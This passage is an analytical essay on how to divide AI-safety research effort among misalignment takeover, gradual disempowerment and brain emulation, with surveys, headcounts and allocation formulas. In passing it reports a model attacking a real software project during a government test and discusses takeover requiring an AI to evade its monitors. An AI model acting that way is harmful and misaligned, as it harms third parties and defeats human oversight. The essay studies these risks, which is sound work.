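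The largest recent exercise of this kind was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against it. Their estimates were 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities, 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 per cent for the concentration of power, and about 17 per cent for misalignment.

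In these figures, "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, both far less severe than extinction. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions have produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for the same date. The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added or used directly as weights for dividing researchers. More usefully, Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about risks such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. These risks have no historical record on which to base an estimate, and the experts still disagreed after three rounds of reading each other's arguments.

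The main change since 2020 seems to be greater concern about how people will use AI that works as intended. When 59 leading figures in AI safety answered a questionnaire before a summit in February 2026, 43 wanted more effort on the risk of people using AI to seize power, while the group on average leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. Their answers partly reflect how much effort each risk already gets, and the organisers had invited people from a fairly narrow circle. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, an Institute for Security and Technology survey of current and former American decision-makers, found that 72 per cent put misuse of AI by adversaries among their top three threats. This fits the old pattern of people worrying most about their own field.

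Gradual automation is hard to find in these results because surveys tend to divide it among several categories or merge it with something else. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models for the most likely primary cause of a catastrophe, and one possible answer combined autonomous weapons, corporations that automate labour, and evolutionary pressure among AI systems. Brain emulation was not among the scenarios named in 2020 or the 24 risks in the Delphi study, so neither gives a figure for it.

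### The evidence in late 2026

Developments in AI itself are probably better evidence than surveys by now. For agentic misalignment, the relevant evidence is whether AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own and whether they do things nobody intended.

The first is well established. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the evaluation group METR estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take people nearly five hours. In February 2026, OpenAI described one of its new models as instrumental in its own creation. Both facts are old for this field and understate what current agents can do. Early in the year, the RAND paper also judged that models had only limited ability to carry out complex security operations on their own. By July, Mythos 5 was attacking a real software project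 in the British government's test.

That incident is also evidence of unintended behaviour, though it's less clear what kind. The model's faulty reasoning about whether its targets were real people could reflect bad judgement in carrying out its assigned task rather than a lasting goal of its own. Small cases of agentic misalignment have now occurred, but they don't settle how likely a takeover is. A takeover would also require an AI system to pursue an unwanted goal persistently and get around the people and software that monitor it.

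Brain emulation has made progress, but from a very low starting point. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of mapping a neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 for the first complete map of a worm's nervous system to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each the map would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Besides a map, researchers need to know how the neurons behave, and no method has yet recorded every spike from every neuron in any animal's brain.

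The most advanced demonstration so far uses a fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walks and grooms itself. The model has no rules for changing the connections between neurons, so it cannot form memories, a serious gap for anyone hoping to copy a person. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will take five years to collect, with doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model trained that way may be closer to a simulation than to an emulation.

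The hypothesis that emulations come first now looks very unlikely. Hanson's scenario allows other AI to get at most halfway to human abilities, and it is already well past that, while the most advanced emulation so far is of a fly that cannot learn. For emulations to come first, progress in other AI would have to stop for a long time, and emulation would have to succeed in the meantime. If the first had a one in ten chance, and the second had a one in ten chance given the first, the probability of emulations coming first would be 1 per cent. Both one in ten figures seem generous. At a probability of 1 per cent, the hundred-to-one split of attention that Hanson complained about in 2016 would be about right if returns to research are logarithmic. If returns follow a square root, emulation should get only about one researcher in 10,000.

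Emulation may still arrive later. AI software already does much of the neuron tracing, which is a large part of why costs have fallen, and more capable AI could speed up the rest. But if advanced AI were already widespread, ems would enter a very different labour market from the one in Hanson's book, so much of his analysis would need reworking.

The evidence on gradual automation is the thinnest, at least for the part that matters most. In early 2026 the RAND researchers found that AI tools made some workers more productive, but they saw no effect yet in economy-wide statistics. They rated forecasts of AI's economic effects among the least reliable signals they reviewed. Their list of indicators to watch includes productivity, how widely firms adopt AI, and how much AI research is automated, but not the share of important decisions that people still make, which is closer to what Kulveit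 and colleagues worry about.

The lack of economic effects so far is only weak evidence against this scenario, because a slow process produces little at first. Surveys may also underrate it. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster as catastrophic than a gradual social change, and their survey's five-year horizon excludes most of the damage a slow process would do. On this evidence, misalignment and gradual automation are both serious possibilities, and nobody has good grounds for saying which is more likely.

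### Scenarios nobody has described

Respondents to the 2020 survey gave the highest median probability to "other scenarios". Some described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. Apart from takeover by a single superintelligent system, almost all the scenarios named in the survey had become prominent only in the four years or so before it. Someone who had divided researchers among the well-known scenarios in 2015 would have put nearly everyone on takeover by a single system.

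The allocation rule handles this missing probability badly. Suppose five named scenarios have a 16 per cent chance each and everything else has the remaining 20 per cent. With square-root returns, "everything else" should get 24 per cent of the effort if it is one scenario, but only 3 per cent if it is ten scenarios with 2 per cent each. With logarithmic returns, it gets 20 per cent either way. Nobody knows how many scenarios are missing, and researchers can't work out countermeasures for scenarios they haven't thought of.

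A researcher can describe new AI futures. Learning here probably takes little effort, in Sandberg's sense, because some of the ideas already exist in people's heads and need only a few weeks of work before others can judge them. Most will turn out to be unlikely or to resemble something familiar. But by describing gradual disempowerment in detail, Kulveit and colleagues turned loosely connected worries about jobs, states and culture into a scenario that others can study and criticise.

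Even a long list of risks needs an allowance for scenarios it doesn't describe. The 24 categories in the Delphi study come from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks, so they cover published risks thoroughly. But the experts had no "other" option, which implicitly sets the probability of undescribed scenarios at zero. Although the 20 per cent figure from 2020 was hardly a measurement, it was closer to the truth than zero.

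### Work that pays off in many futures

One response to this uncertainty is to look for work that doesn't depend on the probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends prioritizing investments that would be useful in many scenarios. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. The paper compares this to military planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

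Suppose that general work is a fraction t as useful in every scenario as specialised work would be in its own scenario. Specialised work is useful only if its scenario happens, which has probability P, so general work is the better choice when t is greater than P. For a scenario with a 16 per cent chance, general work needs to be only about a sixth as useful. For someone who is 70 per cent sure of one scenario, it has to be more than 70 per cent as useful. The case for general work is therefore strongest for people who are unsure which scenario will happen. This comparison assumes that general and specialised work have had equal effort so far. The advantage of general work shrinks as more people take it up, because its returns diminish.

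The paper acknowledges that much of the preparation it recommends won't be finished in time if AGI arrives within the next few years, as some leaders of AI companies expect. It also acknowledges that preparing for speculative futures takes resources away from present problems, and that people can use the threat of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of precaution.

The scenarios in the RAND analysis differ mainly in when advanced AI arrives and what technology it uses, which is a bigger problem for dividing effort among AI futures. An investment that is useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050 may still help in only one kind of future. Evaluating AI systems, for example, is very useful against misalignment but would help much less with gradual automation, which could go ahead even if every system passed its tests.

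## When a hypothesis is really neglected

A hypothesis is neglected when it gets less effort than the best division would give it, so a topic with very few researchers can already have enough. For example, if the odds against emulation are ten to one and returns grow with the square root of effort, the best division assigns ten researchers in a thousand to emulation, and an eleventh would do more good elsewhere.

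People often use "neglected" more loosely. Sometimes they mean only that few people work on a topic, which ignores how likely it is, how much is at stake and how fast returns diminish. A field of a thousand people is also neglected if it ought to have ten thousand. Other times they mean that a topic is unfashionable, or little discussed, but a topic can be widely discussed and still have few researchers. For example, gradual disempowerment has been the subject of plenty of posts, interviews and careers advice since early 2025, but very few people research it full time.

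### Where the next researcher should go

A researcher choosing a topic has to take everyone else's choices as given and ask where one more person adds most. That is the scenario with the highest Pᵢ u′(aᵢ), its probability times the slope of its return function at the current workforce. If the stakes differ between scenarios, she should also multiply by Vᵢ. If all newcomers follow this rule and returns diminish from the start, the field moves towards the best division, because each newcomer goes where the shortage is worst.

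Suppose 100 people study ordinary AI, one person studies ems, and ordinary AI is ten times as likely. If returns are logarithmic, the value of adding one person is proportional to a scenario's probability divided by the number of people already studying it. With relative probabilities of 10 and 1, that is 10/100 = 0.1 for ordinary AI and 1/1 = 1 for ems, so the next person adds ten times as much by studying ems. The advantage shrinks as more people join and disappears once ten people study ems, so the next nine newcomers should all study ems.

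The factor of ten applies only to the newcomer's first few hours, because returns diminish as she works. Her whole contribution is log 2 = 0.69 on ems and 10 × log(101/100) = 0.10 on ordinary AI, so it is about seven times as large on ems. The next nine people should still choose ems.

With square-root returns, the slope is 1/(2√a) and both products are 0.5. The two topics are therefore equally good choices for the next person, and neither is neglected.

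If the value of research grew as log a, the first person to study any scenario would be infinitely valuable, however far-fetched the scenario. Using log(1 + a/c) instead fixes this by accounting for background knowledge, which the constant c expresses as an equivalent number of researchers. The slope is then 1/(a + c), which is finite when a is zero. When a is much larger than c, the curve behaves like the ordinary logarithm.

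How much this matters depends on c. For the same 100 people, one person and odds of ten to one:

| Background knowledge c, in researchers | Value of the next person on ems, relative to ordinary AI | Newcomers who should choose ems first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

If existing economics and neuroscience are worth more than about eleven researchers, even the first em researcher would have done more good working on ordinary AI. Hanson wrote his book largely by applying standard results from other fields, so c is unlikely to be close to zero. It is harder to say how much those results would help someone who hadn't read the book.

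### The argument for neglected topics

In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson advised thinkers who are free to choose their topics that they can easily make disproportionate progress on neglected ones. His advice rests on four assumptions, any of which can be false: early work on a topic is easy, the hypothesis has a real chance of being true, few other people will start working on it, and somebody can use the results.

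Some topics yield nothing until enough people work on them, which breaks the assumption that early work is easy. Suppose em research produces no further results until it has ten people, and then catches up with the logarithmic curve. A lone newcomer adds nothing, so the rule favors ordinary AI for the next researcher and for everyone after her. But nine people who arrive together add 2.3, against 0.86 if all nine join ordinary AI, so the topic is badly neglected. No individual has a reason to enter it, but a funder who can hire nine people at once has a reason to support it.

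Hanson dismissed thresholds because he had seen returns diminish within his own book. That is reasonable evidence about one person applying existing theory to a new scenario, but weak evidence about building emulations, where half a brain scan is worth less than half as much as a whole one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that scanning one human brain within a year would take around 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers.

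*The hypothesis has a real chance.* A topic may be empty because people looked at it and decided it was bad. Suppose half of all unstudied scenarios are worth studying, and a researcher who looks at one passes over 90 per cent of the bad ones and 50 per cent of the good ones. A scenario that one researcher has passed over then has a 36 per cent chance of being worth studying. After three independent refusals the chance is 15 per cent. If nobody has looked, it is still 50 per cent, so a newcomer should find out whether the topic has been rejected or merely overlooked. (Refusals that follow fashion aren't independent, and they tell her much less.)

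A commenter under *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* gave an explanation of this kind for why researchers pay so little attention to big-picture work on AI and society. The commenter wrote that most such work is really bad and that busy people are picky about what they read. That may well be true, but it is a reason to doubt the average paper, and a topic full of bad papers can still have easy results for a competent researcher to find.

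*Few others will come.* Neglect depends on how many people will have worked on a topic by the time anyone needs the results. Suppose nine others will join the lone em researcher whatever the newcomer does, while ordinary AI stays at 100 researchers. The newcomer is then the eleventh person and adds 0.095 instead of 0.69, so she would have done slightly more good on ordinary AI.

AI safety shows how quickly a neglected field can fill. By one automated count, three leading machine-learning conferences accepted a total of nine safety papers in 2019. In 2026, two of the three accepted a total of 999. Later researchers would probably have done much of what the few people working in 2019 did directly. The stronger argument that those early researchers mattered is that they drew others into the field. Anyone who starts a topic today can make the same argument, but others don't always follow. Hanson's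 book got a good deal of attention but didn't draw many researchers to its topic.

The later entrants may include AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people will understand a gradual problem much better once it is under way, and will have powerful AI to help them. On that view, far more capable successors will work on the same problem as today's researchers.

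*The work is usable.* The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in its profile of gradual disempowerment that it is unclear what anyone could do about the risk, and lists a lack of good solutions among the reasons to think it isn't pressing. It still wants more people to work on the problem, mainly to understand it better. These positions are consistent because nobody can tell in advance whether a little-studied problem has no solution or just no solution yet, and a convincing demonstration that nothing will work would at least send later researchers elsewhere. The case for more research would be weaker if a hundred people had already looked for something to do and found nothing.

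The discounts for these doubts multiply together. In the example, the newcomer's advantage on ems was a factor of seven. If she gives even odds to each of three things, that the topic is any good, that nobody else would have done the work, and that anyone will use it, only one eighth of the value is left, so three moderate doubts are enough to erase the advantage. For a fair comparison, she should discount the popular topic for the same doubts, since somebody else would very likely have done that work and plenty of papers on it go unused.

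### Who works on what

According to one September 2025 tally of organisations, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance, policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Most of the technical work concerns misalignment, though some concerns misuse. The tally missed people at organisations that don't describe themselves as working on AI safety, and a member of one research centre said the centre's true number was nearly twice the one listed.

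Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone, meaning the training that companies use to nudge a model towards better output. That would be most of the 600, so the two counts clearly differ in whom they include. Far fewer people work on specialised topics. Arb estimates that 10 to 50 work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of the five large American developers it covers.

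Published papers show the same growth. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking AI ethics. The safety work is concentrated on how models work internally and how they are trained. In the count of three conferences, nearly half of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 are on interpretability or alignment training, while only eight papers are on strategy and forecasting.

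Research on gradual automation is much harder to find. The profile by 80,000 Hours names three research groups and a funder where someone might work on it. In the September 2025 tally, the three groups had about 18 full-time people in total, across all their work. The broader topic of concentration of power through AI had a few dozen people, not all of them full time. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* treats gradual disempowerment as one of several routes to that outcome, so even fewer people work on it. In the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the nearest category includes the alignment of AI-assisted institutions and economies, among other things, and has 13 entries, compared with 57 for red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to see what they do. But the review deliberately leaves out policy, strategy and indirect risks, where most work on gradual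 automation would belong.

Some research that seems missing exists under other names. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of AI ethics and AI safety papers and found that AI's effects on labour conditions feature much more in the ethics papers. But even a broad search finds little on some parts of the scenario. *Brainrot* (2026) looked for articles on threats to people's minds, such as addiction and the loss of skills they hand over to AI, and found 10 among 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025.

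Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of people dedicated to building brain emulations below 500. A summary of their findings, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), says everyone in the field would fit into "a single workshop room", which suggests the number may be well under 500. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* guesses that the field's funding is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

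### Applying the test

Suppose 600 people work on misalignment and 30 on gradual automation. Both figures are rough, and the second is probably generous. If the stakes are equal, this table shows how much the next researcher adds on gradual automation for every unit she would add on misalignment:

| How much likelier misalignment is | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 20 | 4.5 |
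| 5 times | 4 | 0.9 |
| 10 times | 2 | 0.45 |
| 20 times | 1 | 0.2 |

If the two scenarios are about equally likely, gradual automation is neglected by a wide margin on either curve. Equal odds are a natural starting point because the evidence gave no good grounds for ranking the scenarios by probability. Someone who thinks misalignment is ten times as likely as gradual automation will find gradual automation neglected only if returns are close to logarithmic.

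*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that scenarios where everyone loses power even though technical alignment has been solved are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Somebody will still own the capital and run the state, the author argues, and a few dozen such people with truthful AI advisers could surely agree not to let themselves be pushed aside. The author finds it much more convincing that most people would lose their influence while a small elite kept theirs. The gradual automation scenario includes that outcome, so counting it should bring the odds against the scenario well below ten to one and strengthen the case that it is neglected.

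The headcount could also be wrong. If the odds are ten to one against gradual automation and returns are logarithmic, 60 people should work on it, so counting 30 labour economists or ethicists whose work carries over would close the gap. At even odds, closing it would take 570 such people, and a gap that large is hard to attribute to undercounting.

Hanson's scenario, in which brain emulations ("ems") arrive before other human-level AI, has at most about a 1 per cent chance on current evidence. Relative to the 1,100 people at AI safety organisations, that would justify about 11 people studying what an em society would be like if returns to research are logarithmic, and none if they are square-root. The logarithmic figure would also fall to zero if existing background knowledge were equivalent to the work of 11 researchers. Hanson told AI Impacts that "a dozen could be fine" for a problem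 whose time hasn't come. He was talking about AI risk, but a dozen is also close to the logarithmic figure for em research. The counts of builders don't show whether a dozen people study em society.

The rule takes probabilities as fixed, but people who build emulations change how likely the scenario is, so their work needs a separate test. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* concludes that any new person or funder can have an outsized impact because the field is so small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also starts from the field's small size but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times what the field now spends in a year, but the memo expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within 10, which is too soon for emulation to be ready at anything like current funding. Even with superintelligent help, the chemistry,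 scanning and mouse trials would take about a year, and money spent beforehand would shorten this only slightly. The first emulations would also be expensive to run, needing 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips each. Someone who wants emulations for neuroscience or medicine can ignore these objections, but the field seems to be small for good reasons if the aim is to prepare for advanced AI.

### Should the field centre on catastrophe?

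The shortage of research on gradual automation may come partly from how people define AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) objects to reserving the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. It would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and economic harm.

Their main argument compares two communities. One ranks projects purely by the harm they can be expected to prevent. The other ranks them the same way but considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, so it passes over some projects that would have prevented more harm than the ones it funds. In terms of the allocation rule, the second community sets some shares to zero before doing the calculation, which can't improve the best achievable result.

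They add that the boundary separates problems with common causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. They also describe permanent political disempowerment as a larger version of the damage to democracy that researchers on social harms already study. If they are right, gradual automation falls on the boundary. Researchers looking for sudden catastrophes may treat it as a labour-market problem, while those studying today's labour market may not consider that it could lead to the loss of human control. In Silva's data, only 11 per cent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. The classification method explains some of that gap, because the classifier had to put each paper in a single category and its definition of safety centres on misalignment, misuse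 and loss of control.

One objection to broadening the field is that catastrophic risks may deserve the larger share of effort and would get less of it. The stakes can justify a very uneven split. If a catastrophe is a hundredth as likely as some everyday harm but ten thousand times as bad, it should get a hundred times the effort with logarithmic returns, and ten thousand times with square-root returns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept the principle. In their preferred community, work on catastrophe gets priority whenever it prevents the most harm, but not automatically. They suspect that it often won't prevent the most harm, but they give no estimates, and their case for the broad definition doesn't depend on that suspicion.

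The argument depends on the community being able to judge how much harm a project will prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A community that ranked everything on one scale could therefore favour harms it can already measure and neglect both a sudden takeover and a slow loss of control, since work on either will not show results for years. Setting aside a protected share for catastrophic risks is a crude safeguard against this. It would be less crude if the share also covered slow catastrophes, which the present boundary tends to leave out.

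## Leverage, timing and work that carries over

Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given scenario happens. An unlikely scenario can deserve a lot of work if preparing for it would make an unusually large difference.

The allocation rule weights each scenario's probability by its leverage instead of its stakes. Leverage includes both the stakes and how far research can change the outcome. The best share of effort for scenario i is therefore proportional to (PᵢLᵢ)^(1/r), where Pᵢ is its probability and Lᵢ is its leverage.

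Many writers also count neglect as part of leverage, because a researcher does more good where few others work. That is fine for one person choosing a topic, since Pᵢ times Lᵢ is then what she would add. But anyone dividing a whole community's effort has to leave neglect out of Lᵢ, because the slope of the return function already accounts for it.

The best-developed arguments about leverage concern whether advanced AI arrives early or late. They matter for the choice among AI futures because the date and manner of arrival are linked. If advanced AI arrives in the next year or two, today's leading companies will probably build it, and progress may be very sudden, which makes a takeover by misaligned AI the most pressing worry. Gradual automation needs years to spread through firms and governments, and brain emulation probably needs even longer. A community that prepares only for early arrival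 will therefore work mostly on misalignment, even if it doesn't intend to.

### The case for early dates

If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work will matter more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He assumed logarithmic returns, so the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work done by the time AI arrives. To compare work aimed at early AI with work aimed at late AI, he multiplied three ratios: how likely early AI is relative to late AI, how much better researchers can already see what early AI will require, and how much more work the late problem will eventually get.

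Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates comparing early AI (within 20 years) with late AI (in the 50 years after that). Their median estimates were 0.22 for the likelihood of early AI relative to late AI, and 1.5 and 10 for the other two factors. The product is 3.3, so work aimed at early AI came out about three times as valuable despite its lower probability.

This result is very sensitive to the answers used. Multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With square-root returns, ten times as much total work lowers the value of the next unit by a factor of only 3.2, and the median answers then make early and late work about equally valuable.

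Oscar Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that AI that arrives soon is easier to plan for, because people already know roughly who would build it and how. He also points out that researchers who prepare for an early date can switch to later ones if AI hasn't arrived by then, but those who prepare for a late date can't go back and prepare for an early one.

If researchers can switch later, it can make sense for the share working on an early date to exceed that date's probability. Suppose 100 researchers know that AI will arrive in either five years or ten, with a 30 per cent chance of five. If it hasn't arrived after five years, they will all spend the next five preparing for the later date. Over the ten years they can do 1,000 researcher-years of work, and with logarithmic returns 300 of these should go to preparing for the early date. All 300 have to fit into the first five years,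 so 60 of the 100 researchers should work on the early date now. With square-root returns, 31 should.

### The case for later dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that research on a specific risk is often worth more when the risk is close. Someone who starts decades ahead may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore favoured spending the early years on recruitment, training and deciding what to work on, and doing most of the direct research later.

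He made one exception, for research whose stages must be done in order, though he was less certain of this than of his other points. He was also writing when the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI in 2040. If such AI may now be only a few years away, researchers can see better what it will require, and new recruits have less time to become useful.

In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that today's work attracts more work in proportion, so a 1 per cent increase now is still a 1 per cent increase whenever AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already had, and not on the total amount of future work. With the median answers, work on late AI came out about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

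The inputs are now eleven years old, and the period he called early ends in 2035. If early and late AI had become equally likely and nothing else had changed, both models would favour early work, by factors of 15 and 3. But the second model, the growth model, assumed that work on the late problem was three times as far along. So much safety research now concerns current systems that this ratio has probably reversed. If so, the growth model would favour late work again.

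Delaney lists other advantages of later dates. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years. International agreements take time, and a future American government may be more willing to regulate AI than the current one. The best futures may be easier to reach if society has longer to prepare. However, later dates make it more likely that an autocracy leads AI development.

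### High and low estimates of disaster

Whether to aim early or late also depends on how likely disaster is. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely may still expect that any disaster would most likely come from unusually early AI, before anyone is ready, and so should aim early. Delaney compares this to firefighting. Someone who thinks disaster almost certain may see a real chance of survival only if AI comes late, and so should aim late. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card-playing term for counting on the cards that could still save a losing hand.

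Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving early and an 80 per cent chance of arriving late. An optimist puts the risk of disaster at 20 per cent if AI is early and 2 per cent if it is late, so about 71 per cent of her total risk comes from early AI. A pessimist puts those risks at 99 and 80 per cent, so about 99 per cent of his total chance of avoiding disaster comes from late AI.

These percentages are only a rough guide, because the aim is to work where effort changes the outcome most. A common assumption is that the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as preparation improves. The effect of more preparation is then proportional to the chance of success times the chance of failure, so it is greatest when the two are about equally likely. Weighted by the probability of each date, early work is worth about twice as much as late work to the optimist, while late work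 is worth about 65 times as much as early work to the pessimist.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses the same kind of curve to work out when a funder should spend its money. It finds only occasional cases in which someone who expects AI soon should save for the possibility that it comes late. In those cases, the chance of success is low now but would rise steeply after some decades of preparation, few other catastrophes threaten in the meantime, and influence over AI developers either stays affordable or doesn't matter much. Playing to one's outs therefore makes sense only if people could succeed in the late scenario, however poor their chances in the early one.

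### Three dates compared

Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill question the usual preference for early dates in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January. They compare three dates by which AI might do all of the research that goes into improving AI:

- By the end of 2027, a leading American company would probably get there first, mainly through rapid improvements in software. Governments and most industries would have adopted little AI, and there would be no binding international agreements about it.
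- By 2035, AI would have had a decade to spread through the economy. The United States would probably still lead, but other companies or a government project might have overtaken today's leaders, and China would have a substantial chance of being ahead.
- By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. Progress after that point would probably be slower, and people might have human-level AI workers to help them for a substantial period.

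They then separate two ways of doing good. The first is preventing an AI takeover, and its value is the reduction in risk times the value of the future without a takeover. The second is improving that future, and its value is the improvement times the chance of avoiding a takeover. Work on gradual automation mostly belongs to the second kind, since people in that scenario lose influence without being overthrown.

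Arguments for early dates often look only at how much anyone can reduce the risk of takeover, and ignore how good the future would be if they succeeded. To estimate this, Taylor and MacAskill each gave probabilities for four conditions that a very good future requires. Each row of the table assumes that AI takeover has been avoided and that the rows above it went well. The figures are percentages, with Taylor's first and MacAskill's second:

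| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything is avoided | 76 / 80.1 | 80 / 86.5 | 75 / 80.1 |
| No other great catastrophe | 97 / 98.5 | 96 / 97 | 95 / 95.5 |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57 / 16.0 | 65 / 19.5 | 55 / 13.7 |
| They reflect well and cooperate with others | 50 / 34.5 | 55 / 41.6 | 40 / 40.1 |
| All four, as published | 21 / 4.4 | 27 / 6.8 | 14 / 4.3 |

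The two authors differ by a factor of about four on how likely a very good future is, but only the ratios between dates matter for choosing one. On Taylor's figures the future is worth 29 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and on MacAskill's 54 per cent more, which they summarise as 30 to 50 per cent. The 2035 scenario also beats 2045, by 93 and 58 per cent. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 16 per cent, not 14, which would reduce the 93 to about 75.)

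On Taylor and MacAskill's figures, most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Taylor calls her numbers for those rows guesses, and MacAskill was particularly unsure about the last one. They give extreme concentration of power as the main reason the early date does worse, but that row alone makes 2035 only 5 to 8 per cent better than 2027. The main drawback of 2045 is a greater chance that China dominates, because both expect power to be more concentrated if it does. They also say that the early date could easily have come out on top if they had made the estimates on a different day.

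If the 30 to 50 per cent figure is right, a researcher should aim at the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much there as in the 2035 one, which isn't a high bar. Taylor and MacAskill put the past growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the people and much of the money for AI safety, at 10 to 25 per cent a year. If safety work grew at that rate for eight more years, it would be 2.1 to 6 times its present size. With logarithmic returns, each researcher's work would then matter 2.1 to 6 times as much in the early scenario as in the later one. With square-root returns it would matter 1.5 to 2.4 times as much, so if growth were slow, aiming at the early scenario would have little or no advantage.

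Their advice therefore depends on what someone can offer. Researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start immediately should probably concentrate on early dates if they want to prevent a takeover. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. In the early scenario the field will be short of people rather than money, and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in so little time. With more time, funders could build up organisations gradually and might eventually be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers.

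Forethought tentatively recommends that work on improving the future without a takeover focus on dates more than ten years away, such as 2045. Takeover is probably less likely then, because more people will have worked on preventing it and progress may be slower. The strongest counterargument is that current models learn from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to align, and later AI may not work that way. Taylor and MacAskill couldn't tell whether the future will be easier or harder to improve at later dates. People will understand the problems better, but those who now worry about AI safety will probably have less influence over whoever is building AI.

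This suggests that research on gradual automation has more leverage if AI comes late, which is also when that scenario has had time to develop. The advice for early dates has quickly become outdated. The end of 2027 is only about a year away, so a newcomer who took the advice literally would have very little time to produce anything useful.

### Combining leverage with probability

Taylor and MacAskill deliberately left out how likely each date is. Trevor Levin combines likelihood with leverage in *Timelines to what?*, a post on Multiplier, the blog of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. He starts from when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability, because some of those decisions come years before or after any technical milestone.

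For the timing of the decisions he uses estimates that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. He then multiplies each period's importance by how much a person's work would matter in it:

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
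| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The period before 2029 goes from the least important of the four to the most important, and the period after 2036 goes from first to last. This depends almost entirely on the multipliers, which Levin adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. He says they may be totally wrong. Other multipliers give very different shares:

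| Multipliers, earliest period first | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 35% | 19% | 15% | 31% |
| 5, 1, 1, 1/5 | 59% | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| 1/2, 1, 1, 2 | 6% | 19% | 15% | 60% |

The last row might suit someone who works on improving futures without a takeover and agrees with Taylor and MacAskill that this work matters more on later dates. She could accept Greenblatt's estimates of when the decisions will come and still focus mostly on the period Levin puts last.

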